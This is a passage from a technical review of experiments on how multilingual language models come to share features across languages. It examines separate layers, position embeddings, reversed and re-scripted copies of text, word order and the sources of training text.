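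The models therefore don't need encyclopedia text in both languages to share features. But the experiment changes the style and mix of topics far more than it changes the world that the texts describe, since a random sample of the French web still covers football, elections, recipes and illnesses, as Wikipedia does. The web sample may also contain more mixed-language pages than Wikipedia, which would add one connection between the languages while weakening another. The small loss is evidence against the idea that matched article lists explain the sharing, but it neither supports nor weakens the explanation that models share features because the texts describe the same world.

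### Separate layers for each language

If neither identical words nor matching sources are necessary, the shared parameters are an obvious possible explanation. Wu and colleagues split the model by language, starting from the bottom. In the version with the least separation, each language has its own embeddings, including those that mark a token's position. In others, each language also has its own copy of layers 1 to 3 or 1 to 6, and the vectors from both copies then enter the same upper layers. The upper layers have to be shared because the part of the model that performs the task sits on top of them.

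The split required two precautions. The researchers drew the random replacement words from one language only, which removed the accidental anchors. They also froze the separate layers during fine-tuning, because English examples would otherwise change the English copy but not the French one.

| Separate for each language | XNLI, French | XNLI, Russian | XNLI, Chinese | XNLI, average | Entity F1, average | Parsing, average |
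|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default) | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 68.1 | 52.9 |
| Embeddings | 72.7 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 51.1 |
| Layers 1–3 | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 50.1 |
| Embeddings and layers 1–3 | 69.2 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 48.6 |
| Layers 1–6 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 | 47.6 | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| Embeddings and layers 1–6 | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 | 40.6 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

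Separating the embeddings lowered the XNLI score more than removing the anchors did, to 65.7 compared with 69.1. In these models the layer that predicts the masked word reuses the embeddings, so separating them also separates that layer. Wu and colleagues infer that a common prediction layer also helps to align the languages. That is plausible, but the split also separated the position embeddings and removed the accidental anchors, so the result combines three effects.

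With separate embeddings and three separate layers, the languages share no parameters until layer 4, and the average is still 62.4 percent, 29 points above guessing. With six separate layers, it is 40.6 percent. Wu and colleagues describe this as a fall to random performance, which is accurate for Russian and Chinese (35.8 and 34.4 on XNLI, and single figures on the other two tasks) but not for French, which still scores 51.6 on XNLI, 56.5 on entities and 50.9 on parsing with only two shared layers and no shared tokens.

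Chinese scores 37.4 percent with six separate layers, and most of the loss is probably a failure of transfer from English. Freezing six of the eight layers also limits how well a model can learn the task in any language, and the paper doesn't list the English scores that would show how much. But the French model with six separate layers, whose English half had much the same training, learned enough from English examples to score 61.9 percent in French.

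The table is also relevant to a problem with Fake-English, which is that removing one tie between the languages may change nothing if the other ties are sufficient. When the first three layers were already separate, separating the embeddings as well lowered the parsing average by about 1.5 points. When the first six were already separate, it lowered the average from 35.1 to 19.6, and Russian fell from 31.6 to 6.4. The ties that run through the embeddings, including the anchors, therefore matter much more when the languages share few layers. An experiment that removes only the anchors from an otherwise fully shared model will tend to underestimate how much they can contribute.

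### Where the matching happens

Suppose training on an English passage has led layer 7, one of the common layers, to use a certain direction as a sign that the subject is an animal, which helps it predict "barked". The next passage is in French and has a masked verb. Layer 7 can apply the same rule if the French layers put the information in the same direction, but it has to learn a second rule if they don't. Training therefore pushes the French layers towards using the same direction. This push should be stronger when there are many common layers than when there are only two, which have few rules to reuse.

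On this account, the matching doesn't have to happen in the shared layers. In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested where it happens in multilingual BERT, whose 12 layers are all shared across languages. They replaced the pretrained values of two layers at a time with random ones, fine-tuned the model and measured how much its performance dropped. Resetting the bottom two layers lowered the parsing score by 1 point in English and by an average of 15.8 points in other languages. Resetting the top two lowered neither score. In an ordinary model, then, the lower layers do most of the matching, and the upper layers work on vectors that are already similar.

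This fits the sudden drop between three and six separate layers. A model with three separate layers still has five shared ones, which is enough to finish the matching and then use it. With six, the separate layers have to do the matching themselves, guided only by gradients from the two shared layers at the top.

### Why shared parameters are only half an explanation

Wu and colleagues call parameter sharing the key ingredient, since removing it did far more damage than anything else they tried. Part of this result follows from the way they measured it. Imagine two models with no parameters in common, one English and one French, whose representations have exactly the same shape but point in different directions. If $h(s)$ is the English vector for a sentence $s$, the French vector for its translation is $Q\,h(s)$, where $Q$ is some rotation. A classifier that has learned from English examples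 computes

$$w \cdot h(s)$$

from English sentences, but

$$w \cdot Q\,h(s)$$

from French ones. Unless $Q$ happens to be close to no rotation at all, the second number has little to do with the first, and the French score is near chance. Yet every relation between concepts in one model has an exact counterpart in the other. Zero-shot transfer requires the two languages to use the same coordinates, and common layers are what force them to.

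Shared layers therefore explain how two languages become aligned, but not why a suitable $Q$ exists in the first place. The models that K and colleagues trained on randomly drawn words also shared every layer, yet transferred almost nothing. Something in real text must give the two languages similarly shaped representations. Wu and colleagues propose that the shapes are similar and that a model saves capacity by aligning them. Their comparison of separately trained models supports the first claim, as does *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), which attributes the common shape to the structure of language and the world it describes.

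These experiments give less support to the second half, about saving capacity. Separate layers give a model more parameters, but they also remove the common coordinates, so the drop in transfer could come from either change. A better test would enlarge a model that remains fully shared, but the evidence from such tests is mixed. K and colleagues found that transfer was no worse in their larger models, while *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) reports that too many parameters can do harm.

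Mixture-of-experts models offer a different kind of test because they could separate languages if that were useful. Each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for every token. The router could send Bengali to one set of experts and English to another. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traced which experts four such models used for translated sentences. In the first and last layers, the choice of experts depended heavily on the language. In the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning went to similar experts, most clearly in languages that the model handled well. For Bambara, which the models handle very poorly, the choices differed from the English ones throughout.

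Sharing thus appears even in models that have room to keep languages apart. Training usually penalises uneven use of the experts, which somewhat limits the routers' choices, and the training text of these models contains every link between languages on the list. But the shared middle layers do contribute to performance. When Bandarkar and colleagues steered the routers towards experts that English mathematics problems often activate, one model's score on Bengali problems rose from 77.6 to 82.4 percent. The masked models of Wu and colleagues didn't need a late split between languages for their tasks, but the split makes sense in an autoregressive model, which has to produce a word in a particular language.

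*mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) provides an apparent counterexample, in which a model fails to align its languages even though they share all its parameters and describe the same world. Hua, Yun and Pavlick trained GPT-2-style models on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, written in artificial languages with different tokens for the same squares. They then trained a probe, a small network that reads the board state from the model's vectors, on one language and tested it on another. When the languages shared no tokens, the probe got 53 percent of the squares right in the second language, compared with about 96 percent in the language it was trained on. Sharing one token raised the 53 percent to 82, and sharing two raised it to 97.

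An unusual symmetry in Othello may account for that result, which would make anchors very important if it carried over to natural language. The opening position looks the same after a half-turn of the board or a reflection in either diagonal, if you ignore the names of the squares. A language without anchors therefore fits the board equally well in four orientations, and nothing in the games shows which is right. A model could represent both languages perfectly but in different orientations, and the probe would still fail. One or two shared tokens would settle the orientation. The symmetry would also explain why, in a model with 20 such languages, the languages fell into groups, matching well within each group but poorly between groups. Real text has far fewer symmetries of this kind, since no reshuffling of English words leaves all their patterns of use intact.

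### Greater losses for distant languages

Every split lowered XNLI scores more for Chinese than for Russian, and more for Russian than for French. Separating the embeddings and three layers lowered the score by 4.4 points for French, 7.0 for Russian and 11.9 for Chinese. Wu and colleagues had thought that separate layers might help with a distant language by converting its peculiarities into a common form before the shared layers, but the scores provide no evidence of this.

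The account above would explain this ordering if the French representations are closest in shape to the English ones, because a weak push would then be enough to line them up. All three pairs share parameters to the same degree, so the differences between the columns must come from the languages or their texts. But vocabulary, script and grammar all vary together, as in the earlier comparisons of real languages. The entity and parsing scores are even harder to compare across languages because the test data also differ.

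A tokenizer with few entries for Chinese or Arabic breaks text in those languages into many small pieces, which could by itself make them look distant. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) tested this with 39 autoregressive models of a billion parameters each, trained on either one language or English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. The bilingual models shared all their parameters across both languages, and only the tokenizer changed. They measured alignment by translation retrieval, counting a pair only if it matched in both directions. They measured transfer by comparing how well a bilingual model predicted, for example, French text with how well a French-only model did after training on the same amount of French.

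A fairer vocabulary clearly improved alignment in the first half of the network, but barely changed transfer. In the English–German models, 90 percent of sentences matched their translations by layer 11 with a tokenizer for five languages, but only by layer 13 with one for 419. With either tokenizer, adding English helped French, made little difference to German and made the predictions of Arabic and Chinese worse. This kind of transfer differs from answering XNLI questions after English examples, and a model can do worse on it simply because two languages compete for its parameters. Still, uneven tokenization doesn't explain why distant languages benefit less. Von Rad and colleagues attribute this to a barrier between scripts, but French and German are also related to English, unlike Arabic and Chinese.

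## Reversed sentences and hidden anchors in small models

Dufter and Schütze made their second language out of the first, as K and colleagues had done with Fake-English, to avoid the many differences between real languages. They also used models small enough to train in less than 40 minutes each on a single graphics card, so they could remove ties between the languages one at a time and in combination, and train every version five times from different random starting values.

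Their training text is an easy-to-read English New Testament with about 17,000 sentences and 228,000 words. A tokenizer with 2,048 entries turns it into numbers, and adding 2,048 to each number produces the copy. The paper gives a sentence of seven tokens as an example:

| Place in the sentence | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English token number | 195 | 1291 | 1750 | 853 | 76 | 80 | 8 |
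| Copy token number | 2243 | 3339 | 3798 | 2901 | 2124 | 2128 | 2056 |
| Copy position number, if separate | 129 | 130 | 131 | 132 | 133 | 134 | 135 |

The model has 12 layers, like an ordinary BERT, but its vectors have 64 values instead of 768. It has about a million parameters, compared with 178 million in multilingual BERT.

To measure sharing, Dufter and Schütze combine translation retrieval, with accuracy $\rho$, and word translation, with accuracy $\tau$. Word translation is the same test for single tokens, which the model receives one at a time without any context. The multilinguality score averages both tests over layer 0, where the vectors don't yet contain any information from surrounding words, and layer 8:

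$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{4}(\tau_0 + \tau_8 + \rho_0 + \rho_8)$$

With all the ties in place, the model translated 88 percent of tokens correctly at layer 0 and 79 percent at layer 8. Guessing would be right about once in 2,000 tries. The model retrieved 16 percent of sentences at layer 0 and 97 percent at layer 8. The average of these four results is its score of 0.70.

A low score could mean the model has learned neither language, so Dufter and Schütze also report perplexity. A perplexity of 9 means the model is as uncertain about a masked token as if it had to choose among nine equally likely ones. They measure perplexity on the training text and on part of the King James Old Testament. The archaic English makes perplexity on the Old Testament text high for every version of the model, so only the differences between versions matter there.

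### Ties that survive disjoint vocabularies

Two languages that share no text tokens can still share special tokens, such as the start and mask markers that K and colleagues left in place.

Position embeddings also tie English to the copy. BERT stores a vector for each position and adds it to the embedding of the token there, because token embeddings alone don't indicate word order. The fourth token of a sentence therefore receives the same position vector in English and in the copy. If the model learns in English that position 4 should take information from position 3, it can apply the same rule to the copy. Dufter and Schütze removed this tie by numbering the copy's positions from 129.

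The third tie is the random replacement of some tokens during pretraining, which also created the accidental anchors in the models of Wu and colleagues. Half of the combined vocabulary belongs to the copy, so these replacements turn roughly one token in 130 in an English sentence into a token from the other language.

| Ties removed | Score | Perplexity, training text | Perplexity, King James |
|---|---|---|---|
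| None | 0.70 | 9 | 217 |
| Special tokens | 0.66 | 9 | 227 |
| Random replacement | 0.68 | 9 | 273 |
| Special tokens and random replacement | 0.68 | 8 | 259 |
| Positions | 0.30 | 9 | 216 |
| Positions and random replacement | 0.30 | 10 | 271 |
| Positions and special tokens | 0.20 | 10 | 205 |
| All three | 0.12 | 10 | 254 |

Removing the special tokens alone lowered the score by only 0.04, although they had seemed the most likely hidden anchors. Position embeddings mattered far more. Once the position embeddings were separate, the special tokens also made a clear difference. Shared embeddings had a similar effect in Wu and colleagues' models that shared few layers.

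With all three ties removed, the five runs differed widely in how many words they matched between the two languages. Word translation at layer 0 averaged 18 percent, with a standard deviation of 22. The text evidently contains enough information to match the two languages, but a small model often fails to do so without the ties.

A larger model, with 88 million parameters, scored 0.58 with every tie in place and 0.00 with all three removed. Dufter and Schütze think this supports the idea that limited capacity forces a model to share, although a model of that size can also nearly memorise 17,000 sentences.

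Position embeddings probably help more here than they would with real languages. Every word in the copy has the same position as its English original, whereas real translations change the order and number of words.

### Reversing the copy

Dufter and Schütze next reversed the order of the tokens in every sentence of the copy. The tokenizer splits "He ate wild honey." into *He*, *ate*, *wild*, *hon*, *e*, *y* and the full stop, so the reversed copy contains its versions of the full stop, *y*, *e*, *hon*, *wild*, *ate* and *He*, in that order. Adjacent tokens remain adjacent, and each token is as frequent as before and appears in sentences with the same other tokens. The copy still describes the same events and is still a complete translation.

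The score fell from 0.70 to 0.01, even though the special tokens, positions and random replacement were all still shared. Perplexity barely changed, from 9 to 11 on the training text and from 217 to 209 on the King James text, so the model still predicted masked words about as well as before but had not matched the two languages. Reversed text isn't inherently harder to learn, and *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which GPT-style models learned it as quickly as normal text.

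This result limits the one-world explanation. The model barely aligns the two languages, even though they describe exactly the same world in corresponding sentences and share a single set of parameters. A common world may be necessary for sharing, but it isn't sufficient for every model. The same applies to translations, at least when the two versions appear in separate sentences.

However, this score, like zero-shot transfer, requires both languages to use the same coordinates, so it can't show whether their representations have the same shape. The shapes may well match, because reversing sentences doesn't change which words occur near each other. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the model learned different concepts from the two languages.

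Dufter and Schütze blame absolute positions, where each position has its own fixed vector. In a sentence of $n$ tokens, the token at position $i$ in English stands at position $n+1-i$ in the reversed copy. If "He" is at position 1 in English, its counterpart is at position 7 in a seven-token sentence but at position 12 in a twelve-token one. No position in English consistently corresponds to one position in the copy, so the model can't learn a fixed rule for converting between them.

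The position embeddings fit this account. When the copy had its own positions but normal word order, the model learned similar vectors for positions 1 and 129, 2 and 130, and so on, except at the high positions that only rare long sentences reach. When the copy was reversed and all three ties were gone, this similarity disappeared and the score was 0.00.

Suppose instead that the model records only how far apart two tokens are and in which direction. If English tokens stand at positions $i$ and $j$, the offset between them is $j-i$. In the reversed copy it is

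$$(n+1-j)-(n+1-i) = -(j-i)$$

With relative positions, the sentence length cancels out, so reversing a sentence always turns "one to the left" into "one to the right". Dufter and Schütze therefore suggest that relative positions might help with languages whose word orders differ greatly.

### Why shuffling both languages can do less harm

Shuffling destroys more information than reversal, since the original sentence can't be recovered from it. But when K and colleagues thoroughly shuffled the pretraining sentences in both languages, the model kept most of its margin over chance on XNLI in Spanish. Part of the contrast with reversal may come from the measure, because fine-tuning on labelled English could use similarities that retrieval misses.

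If the sentences in both languages are scrambled, word order doesn't help the model predict a masked word. The best it can do is use the other words in the sentence, regardless of their positions. This works equally well in both languages, so one set of parameters can serve both. If only one language is reversed, word order is still useful in both but follows opposite rules. In English, the word just before "honey" is likely to describe it, while in the reversed copy that word comes just after. The model can predict better by learning a separate rule for each language, which makes its layers less likely to represent the two alike.

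The experiments by Chai and colleagues also suggest that the kind of reordering matters more than the amount. Shuffling whole phrases reversed the order of about 50 percent of word pairs, and shuffling words freely reversed 52 percent. Yet Spanish XNLI accuracy stayed high after the phrase shuffling and fell close to chance after the word shuffling.

Chai and colleagues' phrase result seems to conflict with the reversed Bible, because complete reversal only changes the order of the parts within each phrase and is therefore one of the arrangements that phrase shuffling can produce. The results may differ because the reversal is consistent. After random phrase shuffling, an adjective comes before its noun about as often as after it, so the model has to learn a rule that handles both orders, and such a rule also works in Spanish. In a consistently reversed language, the model can learn a rule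 that handles only one. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and Chai and colleagues also used full-sized models and entire Wikipedias.

Reversal is less of an obstacle when normal and reversed text share tokens. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) treated reversed text as a second language with the same vocabulary, and their models could use in normal text some facts they had learned from reversed text.

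### Different halves of the Bible

In all the experiments so far, the copy contained a translation of every training sentence. Dufter and Schütze then removed these translations by using the first half of the New Testament for English and the second half for the copy, with normal word order in both. They doubled the number of passes through the text to make up for having less of it. The score fell from 0.70 to 0.25, and to 0.07 when the copy also had its own positions.

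Translations thus seem to help, but they aren't essential. The model trained on different halves had no parallel sentences in its training text and no text tokens common to both languages. At layer 8, it still retrieved 50 percent of sentences correctly, compared with 97 percent for the original model.

It is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from losing the translations, because the model also learned the languages less well. Its perplexity was 14 on the training text instead of 9, and 383 on the King James text instead of 217. It was trained on only half as many different sentences in each language, and repeating them doesn't add new contexts for a word. A fairer comparison would use the same half of the sentences in both languages. A score close to 0.70 would mean that the decline came from the missing translations, and a score close to 0.25 would mean that it came from the smaller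 amount of text. Dufter and Schütze don't report such a test.

The split may also have changed the subject matter. If the text follows the usual order of books, the first half is mostly the four Gospels, and the second is Acts, the letters and Revelation. The English half would then be mainly about the life of Jesus, and the copy mainly about the early churches. This would be an extreme version of the comparable-topics problem, in a text with far less variety than Wikipedia.

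More text doesn't always solve the problem. Schäfer and colleagues trained GPT-style models on 1.2 billion tokens from books, also without parallel passages. When the two copies of English were equally common, the embeddings of corresponding tokens had an average cosine similarity of just 0.02.

### The same changes with real languages

Dufter and Schütze repeated the main tests with a full-sized BERT. They pretrained it on English, German and Hindi Wikipedia text, with a separate vocabulary for each language, then fine-tuned it on English XNLI examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

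| Pretraining | English | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 75 | 57 | 45 |
| German reversed | 75 | 41 | 46 |
| All three hidden ties removed | 74 | 37 | 38 |
| Similar foreign words in place of some masked words | 74 | 61 | 54 |

Reversing German reduced its margin over guessing by two-thirds and left the other two languages unchanged, as the Bible experiments would suggest. Dufter and Schütze don't state whether they also reversed the German test sentences. If they didn't, some of the loss occurred because the model had never processed German in its normal order.

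The reversal result is also weak evidence of how much ordinary differences in word order matter, since no real language has the word order of reversed English. For multilingual BERT, Dufter and Schütze compared XNLI accuracy in 14 languages with how closely the word order of the translated sentences follows the English, and found a correlation of 0.46. Turkish had the least similar order but scored 62 percent, while Swahili, with a much more similar order, scored 50. Chai and colleagues likewise found that moving English verbs after their objects hardly affected transfer.

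Removing the three hidden ties nearly eliminated transfer to German and Hindi. Wu and colleagues removed the same ties by giving each language its own embeddings, but their scores fell by only 4.5 points on average, so the two results can't both hold for BERT in general.

The amount of training may explain the conflict. Dufter and Schütze made only two passes through their Wikipedia text, and even their unmodified model reached just 57 percent in German. Their small models also became multilingual very late in training, when perplexity had almost stopped improving. Hidden ties might therefore mainly help a model find the match sooner, so removing them would hurt most when training is short. The ties would then not be strictly necessary, contrary to what Dufter and Schütze conclude, but they could easily decide the outcome of a short experiment.

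The last row of the table supports this. Dufter and Schütze trained simple word vectors for each language separately, aligned the sets of vectors without a dictionary, and used them to find similar words in the other languages. They then replaced 30 percent of the tokens selected for prediction with these words. In the small models, this method made sharing appear earlier in training but raised the final score only from 0.70 to 0.74. In the full-sized model, it raised the Hindi score by 9 points. Since the method used no translations, the information needed to match the languages must already have been in the separate texts.

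### Absolute and relative positions

All these models used absolute positions, so the reversal result might not apply to models with relative ones. *On Difficulties of Cross-Lingual Transfer with Order Differences* (2018) offers some support for the suggestion that relative positions would help. Its parsers transferred to other languages better with relative positions than with absolute ones, and best when they recorded only the distance between words, not the direction. Reversing a sentence leaves these distances unchanged, so such a parser can't detect the reversal. But it also can't use word order to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The study tested only parsing and didn't examine how features become shared in pretraining.

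Ravishankar and Søgaard (2021) made a more direct test in *The Impact of Positional Encodings on Multilingual Compression*, using the same kind of small BERT and the same score. They rearranged the copy instead of reversing it, moving the words that depend on each noun and verb to imitate the word order of Arabic, Basque, Finnish, French, German, Hindi or Swedish. In the Hindi version, for example, "from Abraham to David" becomes "David to Abraham from". They trained models on the Bible and on 50,000 Wikipedia sentences. The table shows the scores averaged over the seven word orders.

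| Type of position | Score, Wikipedia | Score, Bible |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, learned | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Absolute, fixed sine waves | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Absolute, separate from the token vectors | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Relative, simpler version | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Relative, fuller version | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Relative positions made the models better at predicting masked words but clearly worse at matching the languages, the opposite of what Dufter and Schütze had suggested. Ravishankar and Søgaard speculate that when each offset has its own parameters, those parameters get too little learning signal to align two separate vocabularies.

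The models in the third row used absolute positions but kept them apart from the token vectors, and they did no better than the models with relative positions. The benefit seems to come instead from adding the same position vector to the tokens of both languages, which is how a position embedding acts as a hidden anchor. The scoring may exaggerate this benefit, since about half of the gap on Wikipedia between learned absolute and simpler relative positions comes from sentence retrieval at layer 0, where the vectors of the absolute models still include the position itself.

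The distinction between absolute and relative positions is also less sharp than it appears. In the models trained on two languages, the learned absolute vectors came to resemble sine waves. With sine waves of frequency $\omega$, moving $k$ places along a sentence always has the same effect, whatever the starting position $t$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\sin\omega(t+k)\\ \cos\omega(t+k)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega k & \sin\omega k\\ -\sin\omega k & \cos\omega k\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\sin\omega t\\ \cos\omega t\end{pmatrix}$$

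The matrix depends only on $k$, so a model can work out offsets from absolute positions if it needs them.

Ravishankar and Søgaard didn't test complete reversal, where relative positions should have the greatest advantage. They also tested full-sized models on real English, German and Hindi, but without relative positions. In that test, the separated absolute positions did best in English but transferred worse to German and, to a lesser extent, Hindi. Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025), in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, point out that Ravishankar and Søgaard's main experiments used altered English rather than real multilingual text. They trained their own single-language models in seven languages, including Basque, Tamil and Turkish, and relative positions improved the prediction of masked words in all seven. Because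 each model learned only one language, these results don't show how relative positions affect sharing between languages.

Separate position embeddings don't always do harm with real languages either. The survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) reports that when researchers adapted a single-language model to new languages, giving each language its own position embeddings helped in most cases and did harm in a few.

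None of these experiments tested rotary positions, which many recent large models use, including the Llama family. This method rotates the vectors that the model compares in each attention step, so the comparison depends on the offset between two tokens. It adds nothing to the token embeddings. These models therefore lack the kind of hidden anchor that mattered most in the small BERT models, and they must share features across languages for other reasons.

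## Changing script and word order together

The reversed Bible that Dufter and Schütze used differed from English in both its tokens and its word order. The match between the languages almost disappeared, but the experiment can't show whether reversal alone causes this or does so only when the languages have no words in common. In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan separated the two changes. They also used four languages instead of one, and about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, several hundred times as much as the Bible experiments.

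They altered English, French, Hindi and Arabic in four ways and trained a masked language model on each of the 16 pairs of a real language and one of its altered copies. The table shows each change applied to the sentence "Sara ate red apples".

| Change | Result | Tokens shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| New script | ♠ ♥ ♦ ♣ | None |
| Reversed order | apples red ate Sara | All |
| Random order | red Sara apples ate | All |
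| Another language's syntax | Sara ate apples red | All |

For the last change, a parser finds the words that depend on each noun and verb, and a program rearranges them to match another language's word order. The program puts English text in French order and text in the other three languages in English order. The new script doesn't change BERT's special markers, so the copy and the original still share them.

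Deshpande and colleagues fine-tuned each model on task examples in the real language and tested it on examples in the copy. A low score could mean that transfer failed, or merely that scrambled sentences are hard in any case. To tell these apart, they also fine-tuned the same model directly on examples in the copy, and subtracted:

$$\text{gap} = \text{score with examples in the original} - \text{score with examples in the copy}$$

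On reversed Hindi, for example, XNLI accuracy was 43.9 percent after fine-tuning on normal Hindi and 59.6 percent after fine-tuning on reversed Hindi, a gap of −15.7 percentage points. A gap close to zero would mean that examples in the real language are as useful as examples in the copy. For comparison, a second model was trained on the real language alone and had never processed the copy before the test.

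### One change at a time

These are the average gaps over the four languages, in points. The columns marked "untrained" give the gap for the model that was not pretrained on the copy.

| Change | XNLI | XNLI, untrained | Entities | Entities, untrained | Tagging | Tagging, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New script | −1.0 | −36.7 | −1.9 | −82.6 | −0.4 | −95.0 |
| Reversed order | −10.2 | −13.0 | −49.1 | −46.7 | −30.2 | −36.2 |
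| Random order | −3.6 | −8.6 | −26.3 | −35.4 | −11.2 | −25.2 |
| Altered syntax | −0.9 | −1.1 | −14.6 | −16.6 | −4.4 | −7.6 |

Changing the script lowers performance very little, as experiments with Fake-English had already suggested for English. The untrained model fails completely on the new script, so the other model must have learned during pretraining how the two vocabularies match.

The other three rows measure something different, because a model can partly read a copy that keeps the original words without training on it, just as you can read "Sara ate apples red". On XNLI, pretraining on the copy with altered syntax narrowed the gap by only 0.2 points. The small gap in that row is therefore weak evidence about how two languages come to share features, since the model could treat the copy as the same language with some odd sentences.

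The gap for reversed text also varied widely around its average. On part-of-speech tagging, it was 0.7 points in English, 22.7 in French, 23.0 in Arabic and 74.5 in Hindi. In Hindi and Arabic, the gap was the same to a tenth of a point whether or not the model had trained on reversed text. Two separately trained models rarely agree that closely, so there may be an error in these runs. If the figures are right, training on reversed text did not help the models transfer what they had learned from normal text in those two languages.

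### Both changes at once

For English only, Deshpande and colleagues then combined the new script with each change of order.

| Change to English | XNLI | Entities | Tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| New script | −2.1 | −2.3 | −0.5 |
| Reversed | −3.4 | −44.5 | −0.7 |
| Reversed, new script | −19.2 | −51.5 | −42.7 |
| Random order | −5.0 | −28.5 | −11.9 |
| Random order, new script | −27.7 | −46.3 | −59.0 |
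| French syntax | −1.8 | −7.8 | −0.9 |
| French syntax, new script | −5.7 | −14.2 | −2.0 |

Reversed English in a new script lost 19.2 points on XNLI and 42.7 on tagging, while the separate effects of the two changes add up to losses of only 5.5 and 1.2. Random word order shows the same pattern.

A likely reason is that the model can use familiar tokens to compensate for a changed word order, and familiar word order to compensate for changed tokens. If only the order changes, what the model has learned about each token still applies. It can also infer the meaning of an unfamiliar token from its position and neighbours, provided the order stays the same. With a reversed copy in a new script, the model can do neither and has to rely mostly on which words occur together.

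Entity recognition fits this account less well, because reversal alone lowered the score by 44.5 points and left little room for a further drop from the new script. Reversal alone also lowered XNLI and tagging scores less in English than in the other languages. In Hindi, reversal with shared words brought XNLI accuracy to within about 11 points of guessing, so a combined test there could not have shown such a contrast.

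The rows with French syntax are the most relevant to real languages. In those rows, the new script added 3.9 points to the loss on XNLI, 6.4 on entities and 1.1 on tagging. Part of that comes from the script alone. The remaining joint effect is about 2 points on XNLI, 4 on entities and less than 1 on tagging, and the paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs. Another of its results gives a rough idea of the noise. In question answering, where the model marks the answer in a passage, it scored 10.6 points higher with examples in normal Hindi than with examples in the new-script copy, even though the researchers tested it on that copy.

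French is also a mild test, since its basic word order is close to English. No combined experiment in the paper gives English the verb-final order of Hindi or Japanese. Chai and colleagues came closer by moving English verbs after their objects, with languages that shared no vocabulary. Moving the verbs barely affected XNLI scores, but it raised translation retrieval from 60.6 to 66.9 percent for Hindi and from 58.9 to 64.5 for Turkish, which both put the verb last. For Spanish, which doesn't, retrieval fell from 82.2 to 78.1. Realistic differences in word order thus seem to lower scores on a sensitive measure by several points when no words are shared, far less than reversal does. Philippy and colleagues likewise suspect that reversed and shuffled text exaggerates the importance of word order.

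### Two findings about overlap

The joint effect could reconcile two sets of results. When K et al. and Wu et al. removed all shared tokens, transfer fell only slightly, while some surveys of real languages find better transfer between languages that share more tokens.

Philippy and colleagues argue that word order could explain the difference. In the experiments that removed overlap, similar word order could make up for the missing shared tokens, but where word orders differ, each shared token should help transfer more. In line with this, Philippy and colleagues find that in the plots of Pires and colleagues, overlap and transfer are correlated among language pairs with little overlap, which mostly differ in word order, and that the correlation weakens as overlap grows.

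This is plausible, but one of the supporting examples is weak. Deshpande and colleagues report that Chinese gained from added anchors and attribute the gain to different word orders. Yet Chinese and English have the same basic order, and those anchors were dictionary translations. Also, if realistic changes of order add only a few points to the drop caused by a new script, the interaction can explain small differences between real language pairs, but not the large difference between English–French and English–Japanese.

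The amount of text may matter as much as word order. *Oolong* (Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou, 2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model pretrained on English, on altered versions of English tasks. Giving the sentences French or Japanese word order lowered scores only slightly. Swapping the embeddings of different words, so that the model had to relearn what each token means, lowered scores severely, and they did not recover after further pretraining on 15 million tokens. The models of Deshpande and colleagues had over six times as much text in the new script and learned both vocabularies together from the start. Shared words may therefore help most when a language has little text, and Philippy and colleagues cite another study that found overlap had a stronger effect when training collections were smaller.

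Some direct evidence on scripts comes from real languages. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, once in their own scripts and once in Latin letters. With Latin letters, a sentence in the first language had a stronger influence on how the model handled a second one. Helpful influence increased more than harmful influence, and the change in harmful influence was not statistically significant. But using Latin letters also creates shared tokens, some of them misleading, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the script from the effect of those tokens. *False Friends Are Not Foes* suggests that shared tokens matter in GPT-style models even when the word order is unchanged.

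### Translations, encyclopedias and web pages

In all the experiments above, the copy contained the same sentences as the original, so the training text included a perfect translation of every sentence. To remove the translations, Deshpande and colleagues made the new-script copy from different Wikipedia text of the same size. In another version, they made it from web pages and kept the Wikipedia text for the original language. The table again gives the average gaps across the four languages.

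| Text used for the copy | XNLI | Entities | Tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same Wikipedia sentences | −1.0 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| Other Wikipedia sentences | −1.8 | −4.9 | −0.7 |
| Web pages | −5.9 | −22.0 | −4.2 |

Without the translations, scores fell by less than a point on XNLI and by three points on entity recognition. This is better evidence than the comparison using two halves of the Bible, because neither language had less text than before. The model without translations was trained on twice as many different sentences in total, which may have made up for some of the loss. Even so, a model with plenty of text can transfer between languages with the same grammar without translations.

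Replacing Wikipedia with web pages lowered scores more, including a further 17-point drop on the entity task. The copy still had the grammar of the original, so the loss must come from what the texts discuss or how their authors write. It fits both the comparable-topics and the one-world explanations, as would any loss from a change of subject matter.

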